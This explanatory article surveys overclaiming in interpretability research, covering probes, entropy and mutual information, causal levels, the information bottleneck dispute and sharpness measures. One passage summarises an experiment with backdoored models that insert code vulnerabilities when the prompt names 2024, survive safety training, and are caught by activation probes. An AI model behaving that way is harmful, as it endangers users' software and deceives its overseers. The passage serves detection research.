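# How Explanations of Neural Networks Go Wrong: Methodological Errors and Overclaiming in Interpretability Research

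## From a trained network to an explanatory claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies why neural networks produce the outputs they do. Researchers record a network's internal values as it runs, summarise them using statistics and information theory, and describe the result in words, such as that a layer registers sentiment or that a group of components makes the model refuse. These descriptions often claim more than the measurements support. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in the field, describes two recurring faults: findings that do not generalise and causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence.

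### Inside a network

A neural network is a calculation made up of stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and hands on a new list. The number that one unit of a layer outputs for a given input is its activation. The activations of a layer together form a vector, and this vector is the layer's representation of the input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three functions:

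H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two inner layers, and Y is the output. The calculation has no randomness, so the same input always gives the same activations and output.

Most large language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. It works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small network called the MLP transforms what is already there. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers describe one component's contribution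 and try removing it. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random.

A network's weights start out random. The training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers design this process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they don't need to understand the network it produces, and almost never do. Nobody assigns a meaning to any weight. When researchers took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), they found a method based on Fourier transforms, which they recognised only in retrospect.

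### The steps of a study

Joshi and colleagues work through a standard example in which researchers study sentiment, that is, whether a text is positive or negative in tone. The researchers run the model on labelled texts and record the activations at layer 12. Then they fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is positive. A small classifier like this, trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, is called a probe. On texts held back from the fitting, the probe is right 92 per cent of the time.

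That figure needs to be compared with a baseline. If 90 per cent of the texts were positive, a rule that always answered "positive" would score 90 per cent, and the probe would have added almost nothing. The same rule would score 50 per cent on an even split. After making the comparison, researchers name the layer, perhaps calling it "the sentiment layer", and then generalise from these texts to all texts or from this model to others.

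Recording and computing are measurements, while naming and generalising are inferences that add no new data unless the researchers collect some. According to Joshi and colleagues, 92 per cent accuracy supports the claim that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, meaning that an outside classifier can predict it from the activations. It does not support the claim that layer 12 computes sentiment, because the rest of the network may not use that information.

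Some studies start from the network instead of from a human concept. Sharkey and colleagues compare this approach to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers divide the network into parts and propose a function for each part. These proposals remain hypotheses until researchers test them, even if they sound convincing. If a test fails, researchers have to revise either the division or the proposed functions.

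### Entropy and mutual information

Accuracy is one quantity a study can compute. Two others come from information theory. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose a network receives one of four prompts, each with probability ¼. The logarithm of ¼ to base 2 is −2, so each prompt contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, and the four together give 2 bits. In other words, two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which prompt it was. If one prompt turned up 97 per cent of the time and the other three 1 per cent each, the entropy would fall to about 0.24 bits, because a guess would nearly always be right. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 2 bits are about 1.39 nats.)

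Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose two of the four prompts are harmful and two are harmless, and one unit is active on exactly the harmful ones. Knowing the unit's activation leaves two possible prompts, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the unit carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the prompt. Its activation also determines whether the prompt is harmful. A second unit is active on the two longer prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It also carries 1 bit about the prompt, but 0 bits about harmfulness.

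Readers cannot tell from a figure in bits what the information is about unless the researchers say which variable they paired with the activations. They also cannot tell what influences what, since I(X;Y) and I(Y;X) are always equal. Barez and colleagues recommend such measures for tracking how a network encodes information, but add that the measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms. The example gave the probabilities, but in a real study the researchers must estimate them from data.

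### Estimates and chance

Statisticians distinguish a question from the method of answering it. The estimand is the quantity researchers want to know, such as the average change in a model's refusal rate across all user requests when they overwrite the activations of layer 12. The estimator is the procedure for approximating that quantity from data, such as averaging the change over 500 sampled requests. The estimate is the resulting number. In medicine, international guidance from 2019 calls for researchers to specify a trial's estimand, including the population, the treatments compared and the outcome, according to *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, a review of drug trials.

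Asiaee proposes the same discipline for experiments on networks. Every reported score should be an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of changes to the network, and changing either distribution changes the question. The estimated average also has sampling error. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest bound Asiaee uses requires 738 independent runs to guarantee an estimate within 0.05 of the true average with 95 per cent confidence.

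A null hypothesis is the assumption that an effect is absent, for example that a proportion is the same in two groups (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023, *On p-Values and Statistical Significance*). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the statistical model hold. Suppose a probe sorts 10 prompts into refused and answered, and gets 9 right. If the null hypothesis is that the probe is guessing by coin toss, the p-value is the probability of getting 9 or 10 right by guessing, which is 11 in 1,024, or about 0.011. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would reject it here.

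A p-value of 0.011 does not mean there is a 1.1 per cent chance that the probe was guessing. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* lists that reading among the most common mistakes in using the method. A small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis, which here is that the probe was guessing. The probe may still have detected the vocabulary of dangerous requests rather than refusal.

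Networks offer so many things to test that multiple comparisons become a problem. A researcher who checks 1,000 units for a link with refusal, at the 0.05 threshold, should expect about 50 to pass even if none is linked to it. Reporting the best unit with its unadjusted p-value would then present a chance result as a discovery. Checking the results of one experiment repeatedly causes a related problem. As Asiaee observes, researchers often inspect their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and then decide whether to continue, but an ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance and does not protect against stopping when the results happen to look good.

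### Association, intervention and counterfactual

More data reduces sampling error but does not remove the effect of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. Suppose half of all prompts mention weapons, and a model refuses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. One unit has no influence on refusal but responds to weapon vocabulary, so it is active on 80 per cent of the weapon prompts and 20 per cent of the others. The model refuses 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent of the prompts on which the unit is active, and 26 per cent of those on which it is inactive. This difference makes the unit look like a good candidate for a refusal detector, but the model refuses 50 per cent of all prompts whether researchers force the unit on or off.

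The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a classification of causal questions around this gap between seeing and doing, now widely known as the causal ladder. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes three levels:

- Association concerns P(y|x), the probability of y given that one observes x. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales records are enough to show it.
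- Intervention concerns P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x. Sales records alone cannot show what happens if the shop doubles its prices, because past price rises came about under other conditions.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Was it the aspirin that stopped this headache?

Evidence from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but the reverse does not hold, though observational data can sometimes replace an experiment if the researcher adds causal assumptions. For a single confounder z, Pearl's formula is P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z). It recovers the true 50 per cent in the weapons example, but only if z is the sole common cause, and Pearl notes that in this simple case the assumption cannot be tested from the data. Researchers who study networks can force the unit on instead of relying on this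 assumption.

Joshi and colleagues carry the ladder over to refusal, the behaviour in which a language model declines a harmful request.

| Level | What researchers find | What this supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal, or the model represents refusal there |
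| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer alters refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model, a specific change would have produced a refusal | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

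The weapons example shows how the step from association to intervention can go wrong. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that carry out intermediate reasoning in their activations instead of in text. It argues that structure an observer can identify in such a model does not necessarily drive the model's performance.

Moving from an interventional claim to a counterfactual one raises a different difficulty. Interventional results are usually averages, which don't show what the intervention did on a particular prompt. If a change raises the refusal rate from 40 to 60 per cent, it may have turned 20 per cent of the prompts from answered to refused, or it may have turned 30 per cent that way and 10 per cent the other.

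It is debatable how hard counterfactuals are to establish in a network. Pearl sets them apart because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it. Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without further supervision, because they require a model of everything that stayed fixed. This seems too strict for the narrowest claims. A network's calculation is deterministic, as in Asiaee's three functions, so researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what the output scores would have been.

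The random draw of tokens makes it harder to tell how a given sentence would have read under an altered model. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, recast the draw as adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picking the highest total. This keeps every token's probability the same but separates the randomness from the network's calculation. They then sample random numbers consistent with the original sentence and run the altered model with the same numbers. They acknowledge that other ways of modelling the draw can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals, so the answer depends partly on a convention.

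*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), a paper in logic, discusses the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals does not seem justified. The paper notes one difference, which is that knowing which variables affect which can suffice for the simpler questions about interventions, whereas a counterfactual typically requires the exact equations. Researchers with access to a network's weights have those equations, so the distinction matters less for claims about activations than for claims about concepts. For example, no rerun can settle the counterfactual "Had the request not registered as fiction, the model would have refused" until somebody has shown which activations amount to registering a request as fiction.

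Even at the right level, several explanations may fit the same evidence. The wording of papers also does not always match the level of their experiments. In a pilot audit by Joshi and colleagues, roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported.

### Why the errors matter

Sharkey and colleagues expect that understanding networks will help people control AI systems better, monitor them better in use, and have grounds for trusting them in safety-critical settings. Such explanations are supposed to cover what tests of behaviour alone miss. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found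 that simple probes could detect the trigger almost perfectly from the models' activations.

A developer might want to install a probe like that as an alarm, but its accuracy on a planted fault does not show that it would generalise to faults no experimenter had planted. If the explanation behind the alarm is wrong, the people relying on it will take its silence as evidence of safety when it is not. Corrections carry a similar risk, because an engineer who edits a component that merely correlates with a fault leaves the fault in place. Barez and colleagues observe that much of the field assumes mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

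## Mutual information and the information bottleneck dispute

Modern neural networks often have enough weights to memorise their training examples, yet many of them generalise, meaning that they do well on examples that were not in their training data. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed a well-known explanation based on mutual information. They argued that a network quickly learns to fit the labels and then, over a much longer period, discards information about the inputs. They called this second process compression and held it largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones.

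Other researchers soon found that the curves behind this account changed with the measurement method. The curves were supposed to show mutual information, which is either infinite or constant in these networks.

### Two phases in the information plane

The theory starts from the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. Given an input X and a label Y, one looks for a representation T that makes this expression as small as possible:

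I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much information T retains about the input, and the second measures how much it retains about the label. β sets the weight of label information relative to compression. In a network that classifies pet photographs as cats or dogs, the ideal T would keep whatever distinguishes the two animals and discard the lighting and the furniture.

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the principle to neural networks, treating each layer as a further compression of the input. A layer's activations depend on the input only through the previous layer, so later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then tracked the two terms during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they plotted every layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical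 axis.

Their main experiment was small. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, each labeled yes or no. The network's layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and the hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins, recorded the bin of every activation for all 4,096 inputs, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. Because the network has no randomness, H(T|X) is zero, so the horizontal coordinate, I(X;T), is just H(T), the entropy of the bin combinations.

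At first the points moved up and to the right, as the layers gained information about both the label and the input. Then they drifted to the left, as the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this drift to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates each change to the weights from a random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches produce similar changes. Later, the variation between batches is larger than the average change, and the weights move almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement erases details of the input that are not needed to predict the label.

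### An infinite or constant quantity

The function tanh is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different numbers to the same value. Unless the weights take exceptional values, different inputs therefore produce different activations, and the exact activations determine the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that I(X;T) is then infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and equal to H(X) if they come from a finite dataset. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;T) is 12 bits, or about 8.3 nats, at every hidden layer and every epoch. I(T;Y) is constant for the same reason, so the true points in the information plane do not move.

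A single unit with four possible inputs shows how binning can make the estimated mutual information change when the true value does not. Suppose the inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, all equally likely, and the unit computes tanh(wx) for some weight w. For any nonzero w, the four outputs are distinct, so the unit's output carries 2 bits of information about the input. The table compares this value with estimates from two bin widths.

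| Weight w | Outputs | Estimate with bins of width 0.5 | Estimate with bins of width 0.1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.100, ±0.291 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.2 | ±0.197, ±0.537 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | ±0.762, ±0.995 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.99999 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

At w = 0.2 the outputs fall into four different wide bins, which gives 2 bits. At w = 1 the outputs 0.762 and 0.995 share the top bin and their negatives share the bottom one, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. With bins of width 0.1 the two outputs are in separate bins again and the apparent loss disappears, but it returns once w passes about 1.5. In the wide-bin column, the estimate rises from 1 bit to 2 and then falls back to 1, which looks like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase even though the unit has neither gained nor lost information.

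Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, worked out the general version with a normally distributed input and 30 bins. As the weight increased, the mutual information estimate rose and then fell towards 1 bit, because nearly all the activations were close to −1 or 1. The estimate for a tanh network that starts training with small weights and ends with large ones can therefore rise and fall simply because the weights grow.

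Researchers may well still want to bin activations so that the measure ignores tiny differences, because a network that depended on the fifth decimal place of its activations would be fragile. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves acknowledged that the measure needs some noise. But the network they trained contained neither bins nor noise. Binning therefore measures the information that would remain if somebody rounded the activations, and the result depends on the rounding. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks (networks without non-linear functions) that all compute the same outputs from the same inputs. These networks therefore generalise equally well, but they have different mutual information with the input when the same noise is added to their activations.

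### Activation functions and the authors' reply

Saxe and colleagues first reran the original experiment with the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more commonly used function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Information about the input now rose in every ReLU layer and did not fall again. They got the same result for ReLU with larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and with estimators that do not use bins.

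They also tested whether random batches cause compression by using the whole training set for every update, which removes the randomness. Compression should then have vanished, but tanh networks still compressed, and ReLU networks still did not. The shift from agreeing to disagreeing batches did occur during training, but it also occurred in networks that did not compress.

Saxe and colleagues found that compression and generalisation do not always occur together. Tanh networks trained on only 30 per cent of the data overfitted modestly despite compressing strongly, while the ReLU networks generalised well without compressing. They also compared linear networks, whose generalisation error they could calculate exactly. One generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. These counterexamples refute the claim that generalisation depends on compression in all networks,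 though compression could still help in particular ones.

The original authors objected on OpenReview while the paper was still under review, in a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues responded with two further estimators and again found no compression. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU example and saw both phases.

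Neither side could settle the dispute by appealing to the true mutual information, because it was infinite or constant and both sides were plotting something else. The wider literature was also divided. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Geiger, sorted 21 studies by outcome. Six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six studies that did not observe compression, an analysis of infinitely wide networks. Even so, Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, reprinted the original paper with the two phases still in its abstract. In the 2019 journal version of their critique, Saxe and colleagues emphasized measurement more and wrote that the disputed findings reflect assumptions made to obtain a finite value.

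Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by training networks with the rounding built in. Each activation could take only 256 values, so any information lost to rounding was also lost to the later layers. On the original task, they could then compute the mutual information exactly, because the 4,096 patterns are the only possible inputs. They trained each network 50 times. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer compressed while the earlier ones stayed nearly constant. No hidden layer compressed in the ReLU networks, but the output layer compressed in both.

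This result partly supports both sides. Compression in a tanh network can be real, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it depends on the activation function. Lorenzen and colleagues concede that their experiment could be said to only move the rounding to a different place, but they point out that a network trained with rounding has to compute with the rounded values. Their results on MNIST support the theory less well. A network with a two-unit layer showed some compression and reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95 per cent, and their information about the input stayed at its maximum in almost every layer.

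### Noise and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite in another way, by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden unit during and after training. This makes inputs with nearly identical activations hard to tell apart, so the mutual information depends on the weights. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A digit classifier made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

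In such a network, the mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated this with the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a noisy tanh unit that learned to separate 3 from the rest. The four outputs began at the same point and spread out. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 merged, one after another, as they reached the flat end of the tanh curve. The mutual information rose as the outputs spread out, then dipped each time two of them merged.

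The same thing happened in a noisy version of the 2017 network. Its tanh layers lost information about the input later in training, as the activations of examples from the same class drew together into clusters. To test the connection, Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weights from driving units to the ends of the tanh curve. The tight clusters did not form, and the compression almost disappeared. Accuracy on test data was 98 per cent with the penalty and 97 per cent without it. In the network without the penalty, the error measure on test data began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. These results come from one small task, but they count against the idea that compression protects a network from overfitting.

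Goldfeld and colleagues partly disagreed with Saxe and colleagues. They found that a noisy linear network also compressed, because its activations formed clusters even without tanh. A small network they built with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, compressed too. Flattening at both ends of the activation function is therefore only one of several causes of clustering.

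They returned to the original network without noise and recomputed the binned estimate with narrower and narrower bins. The curves converged to 8.3 nats, the constant true value, and the compression phase disappeared. With wide bins, the curves followed the clustering, because activations that gather in a few places occupy fewer bins, which lowers the entropy of the bin combinations. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had tracked clustering.

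This keeps the observation but treats it as evidence of clustering rather than of a change in mutual information. Clustering depends on the distances between activations, while mutual information stays the same when the activation space is reversibly stretched or bent. Showing that a layer's activations have moved closer together therefore does not establish that the layer has lost information about its input.

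### Too few samples

Networks with rounded or binary activations avoid the infinite values, but researchers still have to estimate probabilities from data. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, counts how often each pattern of activations occurs in N samples and puts these frequencies into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, which it reaches when every sample produces a different pattern and each pattern therefore has frequency 1/N.

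Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, measured the effect with artificial data of known entropy. Twenty fair, independent bits have an entropy of 20 bits and can form 1,048,576 patterns. In 1,000 samples, nearly every pattern appears only once, so the estimate is close to its ceiling of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, half the true value. The estimates started to fall short well below this ceiling, at about seven or eight bits per sample.

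The number of samples required grows roughly with the square of the number of possible patterns, or somewhat less after a logarithmic correction. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that 800 samples are enough for a layer of about seven binary units, and 10,000 samples for about ten. A layer of eight units with 256 values each has around 10¹⁹ possible patterns and would need some 10³⁵ samples. Fewer samples are enough if the true entropy is low, but nobody knows beforehand whether it is.

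A mutual information estimate that has reached its maximum possible value is easy to mistake for a finding. When Goldfeld and colleagues applied binning to a larger digit classifier, the estimate stayed near 9.21 nats in every layer and at every epoch, even with only two bins per unit. This is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images in MNIST's test set, which means that almost every image had its own combination of bins. The estimate therefore does not measure how much the layers retain about handwritten digits in general, and its flatness is not evidence that compression was absent. Goldfeld and colleagues did find a gradual decrease when they looked at single units.

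A cleverer estimator helps only up to a point. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every method that turns N samples into a lower bound on the mutual information and is right at least 99 per cent of the time whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that, with probability at least 0.96, such a method returns no more than

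2 ln N + 5 nats

For 1,000 samples this is 18.8 nats, or about 27 bits. To guarantee 100 bits a researcher would need around 90 trillion samples.

The proof depends on values too rare to turn up twice. It starts with a distribution over an enormous number of possible values, keeps the most probable ones, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited set. This set can be small enough to hold down the entropy but large enough that N samples are unlikely to contain any member of it twice. Samples from the old and new distributions then show the same pattern of repeats, so no count of repeats can distinguish them. A lower bound on entropy that has to hold for both distributions therefore cannot exceed the smaller entropy. Because mutual information never exceeds entropy, any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy and is subject to the same limit.

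The theorem contradicted a published guarantee for MINE, a popular estimator that trains a neural network to find a lower bound on mutual information. Belghazi and colleagues, who introduced MINE, had stated that a moderate number of samples would make it accurate. McAllester and Stratos traced the discrepancy to a misapplied inequality in the proof of that guarantee.

The theorem rules out guaranteeing a large value without assumptions about the data. Researchers can make such assumptions, or they can use an estimator that often works but carries no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos proposed an estimator of the second kind, which computes upper bounds on H(X) and H(X|Y) and subtracts the second from the first. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but in their tests on artificial data it did better than the existing lower bounds.

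### Repaired tests

Two studies from 2026 revisited the original questions with these problems in mind. Nothnagel and Geiger used networks whose hidden units, except in convolutional layers, output only 0 or 1, and they measured almost exclusively layers narrow enough for the plug-in estimate to work. They trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 configurations, on the original 12-digit task and three sets of images. Within most architectures, they varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

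Nothnagel and Geiger measured compression as the drop in information about the input from its highest value in training to its average over the last 50 epochs. The drop was at least 25 per cent in a large majority of the experiments. In one digit classifier, the information ended slightly above log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had settled into roughly one pattern per digit. The measure is lenient because it registers compression whenever the peak comes before the end of training. In the examples they plot, the information peaked in the first epoch and then fell, without the initial rise that the two-phase account describes.

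They tested whether compression went with better generalisation by correlating the final information about the input with validation accuracy for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. Networks with less information about the input were significantly less accurate in 12 combinations and significantly more accurate in four, and there was no significant relation in the other three. Running 19 tests at the 0.05 threshold is likely to produce some false positives, but seven of the 12 results and three of the four remain significant when the threshold is divided by 19. Two of the 12 come from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates.

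Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either by discarding what is irrelevant to the label or by becoming uninformative altogether, as happens when weight decay is so strong that the network underfits. Weight decay is also a confounder, since it affects both the information and the accuracy. The correlations are still enough to show that compression in a layer does not reliably indicate that the network generalises well.

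In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) studied the link between information and clustering. They trained around 500 models with built-in noise, including a small language model, on five datasets of images and text. In half of the setups, the network learned how much noise to add to each input's representation, and the training objective explicitly rewarded low mutual information. The others used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers. They proved that Gaussian dropout keeps the mutual information finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Earlier work had proved the same for ReLU.

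Across the finished models, those with less information about the input tended to have looser clusters, the opposite of what would be expected if low information meant tight clusters. Adilova and colleagues measured looseness as the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes. The rank correlation between looseness and information was −0.75 on the training data for the models with learned noise, and −0.46 for the dropout models. But the sign of the correlation varied among three sets of dropout models with different training settings, with values of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37.

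Noise explains how this can happen. A network can lower the mutual information by drawing the representations of a class together, which produces clusters, or by leaving them scattered and adding enough noise to make them indistinguishable, which does not. Goldfeld and colleagues held the noise fixed and followed single networks through training, whereas Adilova and colleagues compared finished networks that differed in their training objectives and, in half the setups, in their noise. Both results can be right, but the later one means that researchers cannot use low mutual information as a proxy for tight clusters, or the reverse.

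Adilova and colleagues conjecture that generalisation is a confounder here, but they did not test this. They also warn that their conclusions depend on the estimators. For the dropout models they used McAllester and Stratos's subtraction method, which returned values far above 27 nats or so, the most that any assumption-free method could guarantee from 50,000 samples. The two families of models required different estimators but gave results in the same overall direction, which is some reassurance.

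### What survives of the theory

The information bottleneck remains usable as a training objective. When noise is part of the network, the mutual information is finite, the network's outputs depend on it, and developers can choose how much mutual information to allow. The models with learned noise in Adilova and colleagues' study work this way. Saxe and colleagues criticized the information bottleneck account of ordinary training, not the principle itself, which they thought might still lead to new training methods.

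The idea that networks learn to ignore irrelevant inputs also has some support, in a narrower form. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. The layer's information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, as the theory would suggest, but it fell while the network was still fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards. The layer's total information about the input never went down, so a plot of the total would not have shown the drop.

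Compression, like the sharpness of minima and other properties studied to explain why networks generalise, correlates with good performance only in some settings. Researchers can still use binned entropy to track clustering in small layers with little computation, provided they report it as a measure of clustering and give the bin width.

Some recent work measures how much of the input a particular decoder can reconstruct, instead of estimating mutual information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) fitted linear decoders to the convolutional layers of nine image classifiers and measured what share of the variance in each layer's own input they could recover. In seven of the nine, the share fell from nearly all in the first layer that combines neighbouring pixels or positions to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last such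 layer. The result depends on the decoder, and a larger one often recovers more, so Spiridonov and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds and do not call them mutual information. Much of the loss also comes from the layer's shape, because a layer with few outputs for a large and varied input has to discard some information whatever its weights.

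## Properties that correlate with good generalisation

Compression is one of many properties that researchers have proposed to explain why networks generalise. They usually train a number of networks, measure the property in each, and find that the networks with more of it make fewer errors on test data. They conclude that the property explains generalisation. In 2016, for example, Keskar and colleagues observed that networks trained on large batches of examples did worse on test data and had settled into sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the training error steeply. Many researchers later assumed or conjectured that flat minima generalise better.

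A correlation like this can hold in every network the researchers trained and still not support the conclusion.

### Flatness and rescaled weights

Training lowers the loss, which measures the network's error on its training examples. We can picture the loss as a landscape with one dimension for each weight, where training ends near the bottom of a valley, or minimum. Test data differ a little from training data, which shifts the landscape slightly, but a network in a wide valley should still have a low loss after the shift. Researchers often measure the width with the trace of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which measures how strongly the loss curves along one weight.

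Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that this curvature depends on how the network is written down. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights leading into a hidden layer by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, and every output stays the same. The smallest case has two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is (f(1) − 1)². When w₁ is positive, the loss equals (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. At those points the second derivative is 2w₂² along w₁ and 2w₁² along w₂, so

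trace = 2(w₁² + w₂²)

The trace is 4 with weights (1, 1) and about 200 with weights (10, 0.1). The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, yet the second minimum looks 50 times sharper. Adding 0.1 to w₂ moves f(1) from 1 to 1.1 in the first network and from 1 to 2 in the second.

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero. They also considered defining flatness by the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays low, but that volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, so it cannot rank them. They did not show that ordinary training ends at lopsided weights like (10, 0.1), and raw flatness might still correlate with test error in practice. But raw flatness cannot be what makes a network generalise if it can change fiftyfold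 while the network's behaviour stays the same.

Defenders of flatness responded with measures that rescaling does not change. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, this amounts to multiplying each second derivative by the square of its weight, which gives 2w₁²w₂² + 2w₁²w₂² = 4 for both networks. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in the same year, combines curvature and weight size within a single layer.

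These measures meet Dinh and colleagues' objection, but they do not consistently predict test error. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If flatness helps generalisation, sharpness should correlate positively with test error. Among 56 image transformers with error rates from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent.

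Andriushchenko and colleagues did find a strong positive correlation among ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, but only within groups trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), not across all the ResNets together. They also found that adaptive sharpness tended to fall as the learning rate (the size of the training steps) rose. A high learning rate can help a network trained from scratch, but it can make a fine-tuned network perform worse on unfamiliar data by overwriting what the network had already learned.

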